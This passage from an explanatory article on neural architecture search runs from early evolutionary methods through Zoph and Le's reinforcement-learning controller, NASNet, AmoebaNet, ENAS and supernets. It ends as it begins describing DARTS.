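# Neural architecture search from NASNet to differentiable methods, and whether it automates AI design

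## What does it mean to search for a neural network architecture?

Neural architecture search (NAS) uses an algorithm, instead of a human designer, to choose the structure of a neural network. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "frog", by passing numbers through a long series of simple calculations. Its architecture is which calculations it uses and how they are connected. Its weights are the numbers inside those calculations. For decades, computers have set the weights automatically through training, while people have designed the architectures by hand.

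Designing architectures by hand took a lot of labor. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012, led to a series of more complicated hand-designed networks. According to *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search*, a chapter of the textbook *Neuroevolution* (2025) by Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen, graduate students did much of this work by trying out configurations on a hunch. The practice became known in the field as "graduate student descent", a joke on gradient descent, the standard method for training weights. In *Neural Architecture Search*, Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018) described the manual work as slow and error-prone, and automating it as the logical next step for automated machine learning (AutoML), the effort to automate the whole process of building a learning system. Many researchers agreed. A later survey with the same main title, by White, Safari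 and colleagues (2022), reported more than 1,000 papers on the subject in two years.

### Layers, weights and operations

A layer is one step of the calculation that takes an array of numbers from the previous layer and produces a new array. In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, followed by a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative results with zero. A color image 32 pixels square holds 3,072 numbers, so each output of such a layer needs 3,072 weights.

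A convolutional layer uses far fewer weights than a fully connected layer. It slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A 3×3 filter on a color image has 27 weights. The layer uses the same 27 at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the image.

Pooling shrinks the array by replacing each small patch, such as 2×2, with its largest or average value, and it has no weights. A skip connection carries the output of an earlier layer past one or more later layers and combines it with their output, usually by addition. Skip connections make very deep networks easier to train, and ResNet, a hand-designed family of image networks, relies on them.

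Training starts from random weights. The computer runs examples through the network and calculates a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how the loss would change if each individual weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times.

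Someone has to choose the architecture before training begins, because it determines which weights exist. Gradient descent cannot simply adjust the architecture during training, because it works through small numerical changes, such as moving a weight from 0.50 to 0.51, and there are no small steps between a convolution and a pooling operation. The usual procedure is therefore to pick an architecture, train it, measure the result and try another.

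### Why the test set stays out of the search

A network can do well on its training examples by memorizing them, so researchers evaluate it on examples not used to set its weights. They split the data into a training set for setting the weights, a validation set for comparing candidate networks, and a test set for a single final measurement of the best candidate.

The last division matters more in architecture search than in ordinary training because a search compares so many candidates. Suppose 1,000 networks all have a true error rate of 4%, and each is measured on the same 10,000 test images. Chance alone would spread the measured rates, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. If the networks made their mistakes independently, the luckiest would show an error of about 3.4%, despite being no better than the others. (Networks tend to fail on the same hard images, so the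 real effect is smaller.) Choosing the winner on the test set would therefore make luck look like progress. Luck affects validation scores in the same way, so the winner needs to be tested on fresh examples at the end.

### Three benchmarks

Most of the early work in NAS used two collections of images and one of text.

CIFAR-10, the small image benchmark, contains 60,000 color images of 32×32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The standard split has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images but no validation set, so researchers who run a search hold back some of the training images for validation.

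The version of ImageNet that NAS papers use has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Networks commonly process these images at 224×224 pixels, 49 times as many pixels as in a CIFAR-10 image. Papers usually report top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's top-ranked class is correct, and usually measure it on ImageNet's public validation images, which then serve as the test set.

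Penn Treebank is a collection of English text, much of it from newspapers, on which researchers test language models. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The measure is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in the test text and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 60 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 60 equally likely words.

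### Search space, search strategy, performance estimation

Elsken and colleagues divide every NAS method into a search space, the set of architectures the search can produce; a search strategy, the rule for choosing which architecture to try next; and performance estimation, the method for evaluating each candidate. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026), a paper about reasoning in language models, still introduces NAS in the same terms.

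A small example is a network of three layers, where each layer can be a 3×3 convolution, a 5×5 convolution, a pooling operation or an identity operation that passes its input on unchanged. The search space holds 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 networks. The search strategy can be to try them all, and performance estimation can be to train each one fully and evaluate it on the validation set. If each network takes one hour to train on one graphics processor (GPU), the search takes 64 hours, or about 2.7 GPU-days. A GPU-day is one GPU of any model running for one day. It is the field's usual unit of compute, but a rough one, since a new GPU does far more in a day than an old one.

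If the network has twenty layers, a modest number for an image network, the search space grows to 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion networks. Training each one for an hour would take about 46 billion GPU-days, or 125 million years on a single GPU.

That count covers only chains, in which each layer feeds the next. Elsken and colleagues write a chain as a composition of functions, $A = L_n \circ \dots \circ L_1 \circ L_0$. To allow skip connections, they let the input of layer $i$ be a function $g_i$ of all the earlier outputs. The network is a chain if $g_i$ keeps only the most recent output, and a ResNet if $g_i$ sums the most recent output and an earlier one. With twenty layers, there are 190 possible skip connections, each present or absent, which brings the space to around 10⁶⁹ networks.

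Researchers rarely give a search that much freedom. Common search spaces contain from a few thousand to more than 10²⁰ architectures, according to White and colleagues. Both surveys note that building existing knowledge into the space makes good networks easier to find but rules out any that depart far from that knowledge. In the example above, no search strategy can return a network with four layers or a fifth kind of operation.

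The search strategy matters once the space is too large to exhaust. Training 1,000 of the twenty-layer networks covers only about one in a billion. One strategy is to pick the 1,000 at random. An evolutionary algorithm instead keeps a population of trained networks, copies one that scored well, changes a layer in the copy, trains it and adds it to the population. If the algorithm copies only the current best, the population soon fills with near-identical networks and the search stalls, perhaps far from the best region of the space. If it changes too much at each step, it does little better than random choice.

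Performance estimation uses most of the compute in a search. According to *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search*, image networks at the time often needed weeks of training on one GPU, even for CIFAR-10. Researchers therefore trained each candidate for a limited number of steps and assumed that the ranking at that point would match the ranking after full training. They also used a smaller proxy task, running the search on CIFAR-10 and then rebuilding the winning design at a larger size for ImageNet. The chapter considers the early-stopping assumption a good one because early and final performance are often highly correlated. But even when the correlation across all candidates is high, the early ranking can put the best few in the wrong order, and the search has to tell those few apart.

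**The formal definition.** White and colleagues put the whole problem in one expression:

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \operatorname{argmin}_{w} \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the search space, $a$ is one architecture in it, and $w$ stands for the weights. The right-hand part is ordinary training, which finds the weights with the lowest training loss for a given architecture. The left-hand part is the search, which finds the architecture whose trained weights give the lowest validation loss. This is a bilevel optimization problem, meaning that one optimization is nested inside another. It takes a lot of computation because every architecture tried requires a complete training run.

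The definition also holds the dataset, training procedure and computing budget constant. Changing the training procedure may change which architecture performs best.

White and colleagues point out that the three-part scheme does not fully fit one-shot methods, which train a single large network, a supernet, that contains every candidate as a part. These methods choose and evaluate candidates together, so search strategy and performance estimation are no longer separate.

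### How NAS differs from tuning and from training

Ordinary training adjusts the weights of one architecture. Neural architecture search (NAS) chooses the architecture, either by training many candidates or by avoiding the need to train each one separately.

The line between NAS and hyperparameter tuning is less sharp. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (the size of each step in gradient descent) or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Krizhevsky describes a convolutional network that had an error rate of 18% on the CIFAR-10 test set without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). Jasper Snoek then used an automatic method to find better values for the weight decay and other settings, which reduced the error to 15% without changing the architecture. So when a paper reports a new architecture together with new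 training settings, the reader cannot credit the whole gain to the architecture.

People choose an architecture before training, as they do hyperparameters, and White and colleagues note that some researchers therefore count NAS as a branch of hyperparameter tuning. In practice the techniques differ. Most ordinary hyperparameters are independent, so the possible batch sizes stay the same whatever the learning rate, but architectural choices depend on one another. A filter size, for instance, only exists if the layer is a convolution. Many NAS methods also let similar networks share weights so that each need not train from scratch, a shortcut that general tuning methods lack. But when a search varies only the depth, width and image resolution of a network with a fixed layout, White and colleagues accept that "hyperparameter tuning" may be the better name.

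### Before 2016

The idea of searching for an architecture is much older than the name. Harp, Samad and Guha (1989) used a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the better candidates in a population, to design networks that were then trained by backpropagation. They complained that developers had few analytic results or heuristics to guide network design. Miller and colleagues published a similar method the same year, the earliest that Elsken and colleagues know of. Many later systems evolved the weights as well. The best known is NEAT, which Stanley and Miikkulainen introduced in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002). NEAT groups similar networks into species, so that a new structure has time to improve before it must compete with the whole population. It beat the best fixed-structure method on a hard control task. For networks with millions of weights,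 though, gradient descent sets the weights better than evolution does in most supervised tasks, and later evolutionary searches went back to evolving only the structure. From 2013 researchers also had success with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next candidate. Elsken and colleagues credit it with the first automatically tuned networks to beat human experts on competition datasets, in 2016.

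In a small 2016 experiment that connects the older work to the newer, David Ha used NEAT to choose the structure of tiny networks and backpropagation to set their weights. The networks had to sort points in a plane into two groups. *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search* gives each network's score as $f = -E\sqrt{1 + rc}$, where $E$ is its error on the training points, $c$ is its number of connections and $r$ sets how heavily connections count against it. The first networks could only separate the groups with a straight line. When the groups formed concentric circles, the search found networks with many sinusoidal, square and Gaussian functions, which suit a round boundary, even though Ha had supplied only the raw coordinates of the points. According to the chapter, poor backpropagation settings can make the search discard a good structure, because it trains badly and so scores badly.

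Ha published the experiment on his personal blog. Jeff Dean at Google noticed it and wanted to explore the split between structure and weights at a much larger scale. Ha joined Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group, where Barret Zoph and Quoc Le were soon working on the reinforcement-learning search that made NAS a mainstream research topic.

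## How did reinforcement learning design networks, from the first controller to NASNet and shared weights?

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller outputs an architecture as a string of choices. A program builds the network that the string describes (the child network), trains it and measures its accuracy on validation images. That accuracy is the controller's reward in reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a system tries actions, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well.

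The controller's weights determine the probability of picking each filter size, so training can shift that probability gradually, for example from 50% to 51% for a 3×3 filter. Gradient descent needs small steps like these, and it can't take them directly between a 3×3 filter and a 5×5 filter.

### How the controller describes a network

The controller is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary of the earlier steps, called its hidden state, into the next one. Zoph and Le used a small LSTM (long short-term memory), a common recurrent design, with two layers of 35 units. At each step, the LSTM assigns a probability to every option on a fixed menu. The program samples one option from those probabilities and feeds it to the LSTM as the next input, so later choices can depend on earlier ones.

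For each convolutional layer, the controller picks a filter height and width (each 1, 3, 5 or 7) and the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64). In some experiments it also picks the stride, which is how many pixels the filter moves at a time. It does not set the network's depth. In the CIFAR-10 search, the first child networks had 6 layers, and a schedule added two more layers after every 1,600 child networks.

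The controller can also add skip connections. For each pair of layers, it calculates the probability that the earlier layer $j$ feeds the later layer $i$:

$$P(j \text{ feeds } i) = \text{sigmoid}\left(v^{\top} \tanh(W_{\text{prev}} h_j + W_{\text{curr}} h_i)\right)$$

Here $h_j$ and $h_i$ are the controller's hidden states at the two layers, $v$ and the two matrices are weights that the controller learns, and the sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Random connections can produce a network that does not work, so Zoph and Le added repair rules. A layer with no input receives the original image, the final layer collects every unused output, and zeros pad any array too small to combine with the others.

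The search tried 12,800 of about 5 × 10⁵⁸ possible 15-layer networks, given 64 settings for each layer and 105 optional connections between layers.

Each child network trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for 50 epochs, or full passes through the data. The other 5,000 training images served as the validation set. The reward was the cube of the best validation accuracy from the last five epochs. Cubing widens the gap between good networks. For example, accuracies of 0.90 and 0.92 become rewards of 0.729 and 0.779, so a gap of 0.02 grows to 0.05.

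### One REINFORCE update

Let $\theta$ stand for the controller's weights and $R$ for the reward. The aim is to raise $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R]$, the average reward of the architectures that the controller produces. The difficulty is that $R$ comes out of a separate training run, so backpropagation cannot calculate how it depends on $\theta$. REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992, needs only the reward itself and the gradient of the log-probability of the choices:

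$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}; \theta)\, R\right]$$

Here $a_1, \dots, a_T$ are the choices that describe one child. For a batch of $m$ children, Zoph and Le estimate the gradient as

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}; \theta)\,(R_k - b)$$

where $b$ is the baseline, a moving average of the results of earlier children. If a child beats the baseline, its choices become more likely. If it falls short, they become less likely. Subtracting the baseline does not change the gradient on average, because the probabilities of all possible strings always add up to one, but it makes each estimate much less noisy.

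Suppose a controller makes only one choice, between a 3×3 and a 5×5 filter. It has an adjustable score for each, $z_3$ and $z_5$, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Both scores start at zero, so each filter has a 50% chance of being sampled. At these scores, the log-probability of a filter has a gradient of +0.5 with respect to its own score and −0.5 with respect to the other. The controller samples each filter once, and the baseline is 0.750.

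| | 3×3 child | 5×5 child |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 92% | 90% |
| Reward (accuracy cubed) | 0.779 | 0.729 |
| Reward minus baseline | +0.029 | −0.021 |
| Gradient for ($z_3$, $z_5$) | (+0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, +0.5) |
| Product | (+0.0143, −0.0143) | (+0.0105, −0.0105) |

The average of the two products is (+0.0124, −0.0124). With a step size of 10, far larger than a real controller would use, the scores become +0.124 and −0.124, and the chance of choosing a 3×3 filter rises from 50% to 56%.

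Now suppose both children had the 5×5 filter and scored 90%. Without a baseline, the estimate would be (−0.36, +0.36), a strong push toward 5×5 just because both samples had it. With the baseline, the estimate is (+0.0105, −0.0105), a small push toward 3×3.

A real child network depends on dozens of choices, which all receive the same reward. If a 15-layer network does badly, every choice in its description becomes slightly less likely, including the good ones. Good choices stand out only over thousands of children. To train that many, Zoph and Le ran 100 copies of the controller, each with eight children, so 800 networks trained at once on 800 GPUs.

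### What the first searches produced

After training 12,800 child networks, Zoph and Le chose the one with the best validation accuracy, tried several learning rates and other training settings, and trained it fully with the best ones. They did this for three search spaces. The table compares the results with DenseNet, a hand-designed family of networks in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers.

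| Network | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|
| Searched, no strides or pooling, 15 layers | 4.2 | 5.50% |
| Searched, with strides, 20 layers | 2.5 | 6.01% |
| Searched, with pooling, 39 layers | 7.1 | 4.47% |
| The same with 40 more filters per layer | 37.4 | 3.65% |
| DenseNet, comparable version | 27.2 | 3.74% |
| DenseNet-BC | 25.6 | 3.46% |

The main result was an error rate of 3.65%, which was 0.09 points lower than the comparable DenseNet's, or nine images out of 10,000. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The searched network had 10 million more weights than that DenseNet but ran 5% faster. DenseNet-BC had a lower error rate than both, but Zoph and Le do not consider it an exact comparison because it uses 1×1 convolutions to save weights and their network does not.

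People also made several of the decisions behind the best network. The controller designed 13 blocks of three layers each, but the connections within each block followed a fixed pattern. Zoph and Le specified where the two pooling layers could go and limited this search to a set of smaller filter counts. They then added 40 filters to each layer, and this change alone lowered the error rate from 4.47% to 3.65%.

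The 15-layer network is better evidence that the controller found a good structure, because it has few weights for its accuracy. It has many rectangular filters, larger filters in its later layers, and many skip connections that jump over a single layer, as in ResNet. The error rose from 5.50% to 7.97% when Zoph and Le removed all the skip connections, but only to 5.56% when they added every possible one.

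For Penn Treebank, the text benchmark, they searched instead for a recurrent cell, the formula a recurrent network applies at each word to combine the new word $x_t$ with the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$. The simplest version is $h_t = \tanh(W_1 x_t + W_2 h_{t-1})$. The controller built more complicated formulas as trees with eight leaves. At each node, it chose whether to add or multiply the two inputs and which of four functions to apply to the result. It also chose where to connect a separate memory value, an idea borrowed from the LSTM. The search could try 15,000 of the roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ cells in this space. Each child trained for 35 epochs, and its reward was a constant divided by the square of its validation perplexity.

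The best network reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier one. Part of the gain came from size, since it had 54 million weights to the earlier network's 24 million, but the new cell still reached 64.0 with 25 million. The cell also worked on tasks not used in the search. At predicting characters instead of words, it beat an LSTM of the same size, with 1.228 bits per character against 1.243. In Google's translation system, replacing the LSTM with the new cell raised the BLEU score, a measure of how closely the output matches human translations, by 0.5 without any retuning.

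### NASNet and its cells

A child network takes far longer to train on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so repeating the search on ImageNet would have required an enormous amount of computation. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues instead used CIFAR-10 to search for a small building block, the cell, and stacked copies of it into larger networks for ImageNet. They had noticed that successful hand-designed networks, such as ResNet, repeat the same pattern many times. All copies of a cell have the same structure, but each learns its own weights.

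The networks contain two kinds of cell. A normal cell keeps the height and width of the array it receives, and a reduction cell halves both. Each cell takes the outputs of the two cells before it as inputs. Inside the cell, the controller builds five blocks and makes five choices for each:

1. Pick an input from the two cell inputs and the outputs of earlier blocks.
2. Pick another input from the same options.
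3. Pick an operation to apply to the first input.
4. Pick an operation to apply to the other input.
5. Pick whether to add the two results or concatenate them (place them side by side in one larger array).

The cell then concatenates all the block outputs that no other block has used. The two kinds of cell together require 50 choices.

The controller picks from 13 operations: the identity, four kinds of pooling, five ordinary or lightly modified convolutions, and three depthwise-separable convolutions. A depthwise-separable convolution filters each channel separately and then mixes the channels with a 1×1 convolution, which takes far fewer weights than doing both at once.

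The size of the space follows from the five choices. The first block has 2 possible inputs, the second has 3, and the fifth has 6. Each block picks twice, so there are (2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6)², or 720², ways to pick all the inputs. Each block also has 13 × 13 × 2 = 338 ways to pick its two operations and the method of combining them. The number of controller sequences for one cell is therefore

$$720^2 \times 338^5 \approx 2 \times 10^{18}$$

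About 5 × 10³⁶ sequences can describe the two cells together. Many are duplicates, since swapping the two halves of a block changes the sequence but not the network. White and colleagues put the number of unique architectures at 10³⁵, but don't show how they calculated it.

The search trained 20,000 small candidate networks, each with only two normal cells in a row, for 20 epochs each. Zoph and colleagues then fully trained the best 250 and named the winner NASNet-A. This second round reduced the risk of picking a network that only learned quickly at first. They also replaced REINFORCE with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a later reinforcement-learning method, because it was faster and more stable.

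The controller designed only the insides of the two cells. Zoph and colleagues decided how to stack the cells, how many copies to use and how many filters the first cell should have. They followed the common rule of doubling the number of filters whenever the image shrinks. They chose the 13 operations from those already popular in published networks, and ran small experiments before the main search to settle details of the search space, such as applying every separable convolution twice. In the resulting space, even random search ended only a little over one percentage point behind the controller.

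On CIFAR-10, the large version of NASNet-A had an error of 2.40%, averaged over five runs, against 2.56% for the previous record holder, a hand-designed network. Both networks were trained with cutout, which blanks out part of each training image. Without cutout, NASNet-A did worse than the hand-designed network, with an error of 2.97% against 2.86%. NASNet-A also needed a new form of regularization, which disables random paths in each cell more and more often as training goes on.

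For ImageNet, Zoph and colleagues kept the cells they had found on CIFAR-10, stacked more of them, and trained all the weights from scratch. The largest NASNet-A network reached 82.7% top-1 accuracy, 1.2 points above the best published hand-designed network. SENet, a hand-designed network unpublished at the time, had the same accuracy but needed 42.3 billion multiply-add operations per image, against 23.8 billion for NASNet-A. The two accuracies may not be strictly comparable. A later Google paper left SENet out of its comparison on the grounds that SENet's developers had tested it on a different version of the dataset.

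The advantage was larger for small networks meant for phones. NASNet-A reached 74.0% accuracy with about 560 million multiply-adds, while the hand-designed MobileNet reached 70.6% with almost the same number. The features that NASNet-A learned on ImageNet also helped a system for locating objects in photographs score 43.1%, up from the previous best of 39.1%.

### Evolution in nearly the same space

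NASNet's results did not show that reinforcement learning was the best way to explore its search space. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, replaced the controller with an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps a population of 100 networks, initially random. In each cycle, it draws 25 of them at random and trains an altered copy of the most accurate one. The alteration reroutes one input inside a cell or replaces one operation, but in 5% of cases the copy is unchanged.

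The algorithm then removes the oldest network from the population, even if it is also the best, whereas the usual practice is to remove the worst. Real and colleagues suggest that removing the oldest helps because training results depend partly on luck. If only the worst networks are removed, an ordinary network that trains well once by chance can stay in the population for the whole search and leave many descendants. When every network has a limited lifetime, an architecture can persist only if its copies also train well. Removing the oldest worked better in a toy problem where noise was the only difficulty, but Real and colleagues leave a full test of the explanation to later work.

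The paper also compares evolution, reinforcement learning and random search. Each method ran five times and tried 20,000 networks per run, with the same code for building, training and testing them. Evolution found accurate networks sooner than reinforcement learning. By the end, the networks from these two methods were similarly accurate, but the evolved ones needed less computation to run.

Real and colleagues' best network, AmoebaNet-A, had an error of 3.34% on CIFAR-10, against 3.41% for a NASNet-A of about the same size. On ImageNet its accuracy was 82.8%, against 82.7% for NASNet-A. These comparisons are looser than the controlled one because the search spaces differed slightly. AmoebaNet's had 8 operations instead of 13 and always added the two results in a block, which leaves 720² × 64⁵, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, sequences per cell, roughly 4,000 times fewer than in NASNet's.

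A much larger AmoebaNet-A, with 469 million weights, set an ImageNet accuracy record of 83.9%. Enlarging the network by hand raised its accuracy by 1.1 points, while replacing NASNet's cells with evolved ones had added only 0.1.

According to White and colleagues, reinforcement learning later lost its prominence in NAS because evolution and Bayesian optimization outperformed it in direct comparisons. In the AmoebaNet experiment, the difference in final accuracy was modest. But evolution is also much simpler, since it has no controller to train and Real and colleagues adjusted only two of its settings.

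### ENAS: one set of weights for every child

Evolutionary search still trained every candidate from scratch, as NASNet's search did, and both discarded the trained weights afterward. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, which kept the weights and shared them among all candidates.

ENAS treats every possible child as part of one large graph. The nodes are calculations, and the edges are the routes data can take between them. The controller describes a child by picking which edges to use and what each node calculates. Each possible calculation has its own weights, and every child that includes the calculation shares them.

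The recurrent cell in ENAS, for example, has 12 nodes. Node 1 receives the new word and the previous hidden state. Every later node takes its input from one earlier node, multiplies it by a weight matrix and applies one of four functions. There is one matrix for each pair of nodes, such as $W_{2,1}$ for the route from node 1 to node 2. If two child networks both send the output of node 1 to node 2, both use $W_{2,1}$, even if they differ everywhere else. The 12 nodes form 66 pairs, so 66 matrices are enough to connect the nodes in all of the roughly 10¹⁵ possible cells.

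#### The two phases

ENAS alternates between training the shared weights, $\omega$, and training the controller, $\theta$.

In the first phase, the controller stays fixed while the shared weights go through one full pass over the training data. For each small batch of examples, the controller samples a child, and gradient descent adjusts only the weights that this child uses. The controller could also sample several children, $c_1, \dots, c_M$, for each batch. The update would then follow the average of their gradients:

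$$\frac{\nabla_\omega L(c_1, \omega) + \dots + \nabla_\omega L(c_M, \omega)}{M}$$

Here $L(c, \omega)$ is the training loss of child $c$ with the shared weights. Pham and colleagues were surprised to find that one child per batch ($M = 1$) was enough.

In the second phase, the shared weights stay fixed and the controller trains for about 2,000 steps. It samples child networks, tests them with the shared weights on a small batch of validation data, and updates itself using REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline. The reward is the accuracy on that batch for images, and a constant divided by the perplexity for text.

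The CIFAR-10 search ran for 310 epochs. At 2,000 controller steps per epoch, the controller would have tested child networks more than 600,000 times, compared with 20,000 for NASNet's controller. But each test was far less informative than one of NASNet's because the child networks were not trained individually.

#### How the final architecture is picked

Once the search ends, the controller samples several architectures. ENAS scores each on one small batch of validation data using the shared weights, then trains only the highest-scoring one from scratch. At the same stage, NASNet's search fully trained 250 finalists.

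Using a single batch saves a lot of time but makes the choice noisy. For a network with a true accuracy of 90%, accuracy measured on 128 images, the batch size ENAS uses in training, has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. Testing all the candidates on the same images would reduce the error in their ranking but not remove it. Pham and colleagues report that training all the sampled architectures and picking the best would have given similar results, but they suggest that skipping this step explains why ENAS scored slightly below NASNet.

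#### Results

On Penn Treebank, ENAS found a cell with a perplexity of 55.8, against 62.4 for the cell from 2016. Pham and colleagues credit the improvement entirely to the cell's architecture, but other results in their table make this doubtful. Training methods for recurrent networks had improved since 2016. With more careful tuning, a hand-designed LSTM with 24 million weights reached 59.5, which beat the 2016 cell. Another LSTM of that size reached 57.3 with newer regularization. The ENAS cell, also with 24 million weights, was about 1.5 points better than the second LSTM. A third LSTM, with a different output layer, came within 0.2 points of the ENAS cell.

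On CIFAR-10, Pham and colleagues tried two search spaces. One contained about 1.6 × 10²⁹ complete 12-layer networks, with six possible operations per layer and any pattern of skip connections. The best network they found had an error of 4.23%, which fell to 3.87% when they added filters by hand.

The other space contained normal and reduction cells like NASNet's, with a choice of five operations. If we count as we did for NASNet, each cell has 720² × 25⁵, or about 5 × 10¹², possible descriptions. (The paper gives 1.3 × 10¹¹ for both cells together, from a formula that seems to count the choice of operations once per cell instead of once per node.) The best pair of cells had an error of 3.54%, or 2.89% with cutout, compared with 3.41% and 2.65% for NASNet-A. ENAS nearly matched NASNet using a single GPU for less than a day.

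### Supernets after ENAS

The large graph in ENAS is a supernet. White and colleagues trace the idea to a 2016 paper by Saxena and Verbeek and say that several papers, including ENAS, made it popular in 2018.

Supernets save so much computation because the number of architectures grows much faster than the supernet. A chain of 20 layers with four possible operations per layer can form 1.1 trillion networks, but a supernet containing all of them needs 80 operations. Adding a fifth option to every layer increases the supernet to 100 operations and the number of networks to about 95 trillion.

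A supernet is useful only if architectures that score well with shared weights also do well when trained on their own. Guo, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Single Path One-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Uniform Sampling* (2019) that training the weights and the search strategy together, as ENAS does, makes this less likely. Early in the search, the controller may favor certain operations for no good reason. Those operations then receive more training and score better, so the controller favors them even more. Architectures that use the neglected operations look bad only because their weights have had little training.

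Their solution was to train the supernet first and search afterward. During training, each step picks an architecture $a$ at random, without favoring any, and updates only the weights that it uses:

$$W_{\mathcal{A}} = \operatorname{argmin}_W \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \Gamma(\mathcal{A})}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(a, W(a))\right]$$

Here $\Gamma(\mathcal{A})$ is a fixed distribution over the search space and $W(a)$ is the part of the shared weights that architecture $a$ uses. The search then looks for the architecture with the highest validation accuracy under the finished weights:

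$$a^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \text{ACC}_{\text{val}}(a, W_{\mathcal{A}}(a))$$

For this second stage, Guo and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm with 50 candidates per generation and 20 generations. Candidates need no gradient descent. Before testing each one, the algorithm only recalculates the averages that the network uses to rescale its layer outputs, which takes a few seconds. The search does not change the supernet, so engineers can reuse it for many searches with different requirements, such as finding the best network that runs within 100 milliseconds and then the best that runs within 200.

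Guo and colleagues reported better results than earlier shared-weight methods, but they acknowledged that no theory guarantees a fixed distribution will work better than one that changes during the search. They thought joint training might be too hard for the methods available at the time.

White and colleagues describe two other ways to give candidate networks their weights. SMASH (2018) trains a separate network, called a hypernetwork, to generate the weights for any architecture it receives. Once-for-All (2020) trains a supernet containing networks of many sizes, starting with the largest and gradually including smaller ones, so that engineers can extract a suitable network for each device.

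The two-stage method is still in use. *CrossNAS* (2025) applies it to networks for chips that calculate inside their memory. Researchers have also extended supernets to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In *Agentic neural architecture search for clinical prediction from electronic health records* (2026), the supernet is the largest transformer in the search space, and each candidate uses only some of its layers and part of each layer's width. *Elastic Architecture Search for Efficient Language Models* (2025) describes a supernet that trains on Wikipedia and a collection of books. The selected architecture then goes through this pretraining again on its own. *LLM Compression with Jointly Optimizing Architectural and Quantization choices* (2026) starts from an existing language model and uses a supernet to find a smaller version.

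The most recent method of this kind, *LESS* (Gandhi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), briefly trains each candidate before testing it. *LESS* first trains a supernet for 25 epochs. In each of 60 rounds, an evolutionary algorithm then proposes 12 new architectures to compete with the current best. Every candidate gets a temporary copy of the supernet and six training steps, and only the winner's copy carries over to the next round. At each step, the candidate trains together with other architectures that use the operations it leaves out, so that all operations are trained equally.

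Gandhi and colleagues tested LESS on NAS-Bench-201, a public collection of 15,625 cells with known accuracies. The search took about seven minutes on one GPU and returned cells with an average CIFAR-10 test accuracy of 93.19%. The six training steps raised the validation accuracy of the selected cell by 0.58 percentage points, but that of the best cell the search found by only 0.05. So the search was already finding good cells without the extra training, but often failed to select them. In earlier results that Gandhi and colleagues list for comparison, the cell ENAS selects on the same benchmark has an accuracy of only 54.30%.

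## How does differentiable architecture search work?

ENAS trained its shared weights by gradient descent, but it still needed a controller to choose among child networks. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018), short for differentiable architecture search, removed the controller. During the search, it runs all the possible operations side by side and gives each one a share of the output that gradient descent can adjust directly. When the search ends, it keeps only the operations with the largest shares.

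### The cell

Like NASNet's search, DARTS looks for a normal cell and a reduction cell and stacks copies of them into a network. Each cell has seven nodes, and each node is an array of numbers. Two nodes hold the outputs of the two previous cells. Four intermediate nodes hold the results of the cell's computations, and the last node concatenates those four to form the cell's output.

During the search, each intermediate node receives data from both inputs and from every earlier intermediate node. The four nodes therefore have 2, 3, 4 and 5 incoming connections, or edges, which makes 14 in total. Node $i$ adds up what arrives:

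$$x^{(i)} = \sum_{j<i} o^{(i,j)}\left(x^{(j)}\right)$$

Here $o^{(i,j)}$ is the operation on the edge between nodes $j$ and $i$. There are eight candidates for every edge:

- 3×3 and 5×5 separable convolutions
- 3×3 and 5×5 dilated separable convolutions, which leave gaps between the pixels they read and so cover a larger area with the same number of weights
- 3×3 max pooling and 3×3 average pooling
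- the identity
- "zero", which outputs only zeros and so amounts to having no connection

DARTS has one adjustable number, $\alpha$, for each of the 8 operations on each of a cell's 14 edges, which makes 112 numbers. All the normal cells share one set of 112, and all the reduction cells share another, so 224 numbers describe the whole architecture. The ordinary weights inside the operations are separate, and each copy of a cell has its own.

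### A mixture on every edge

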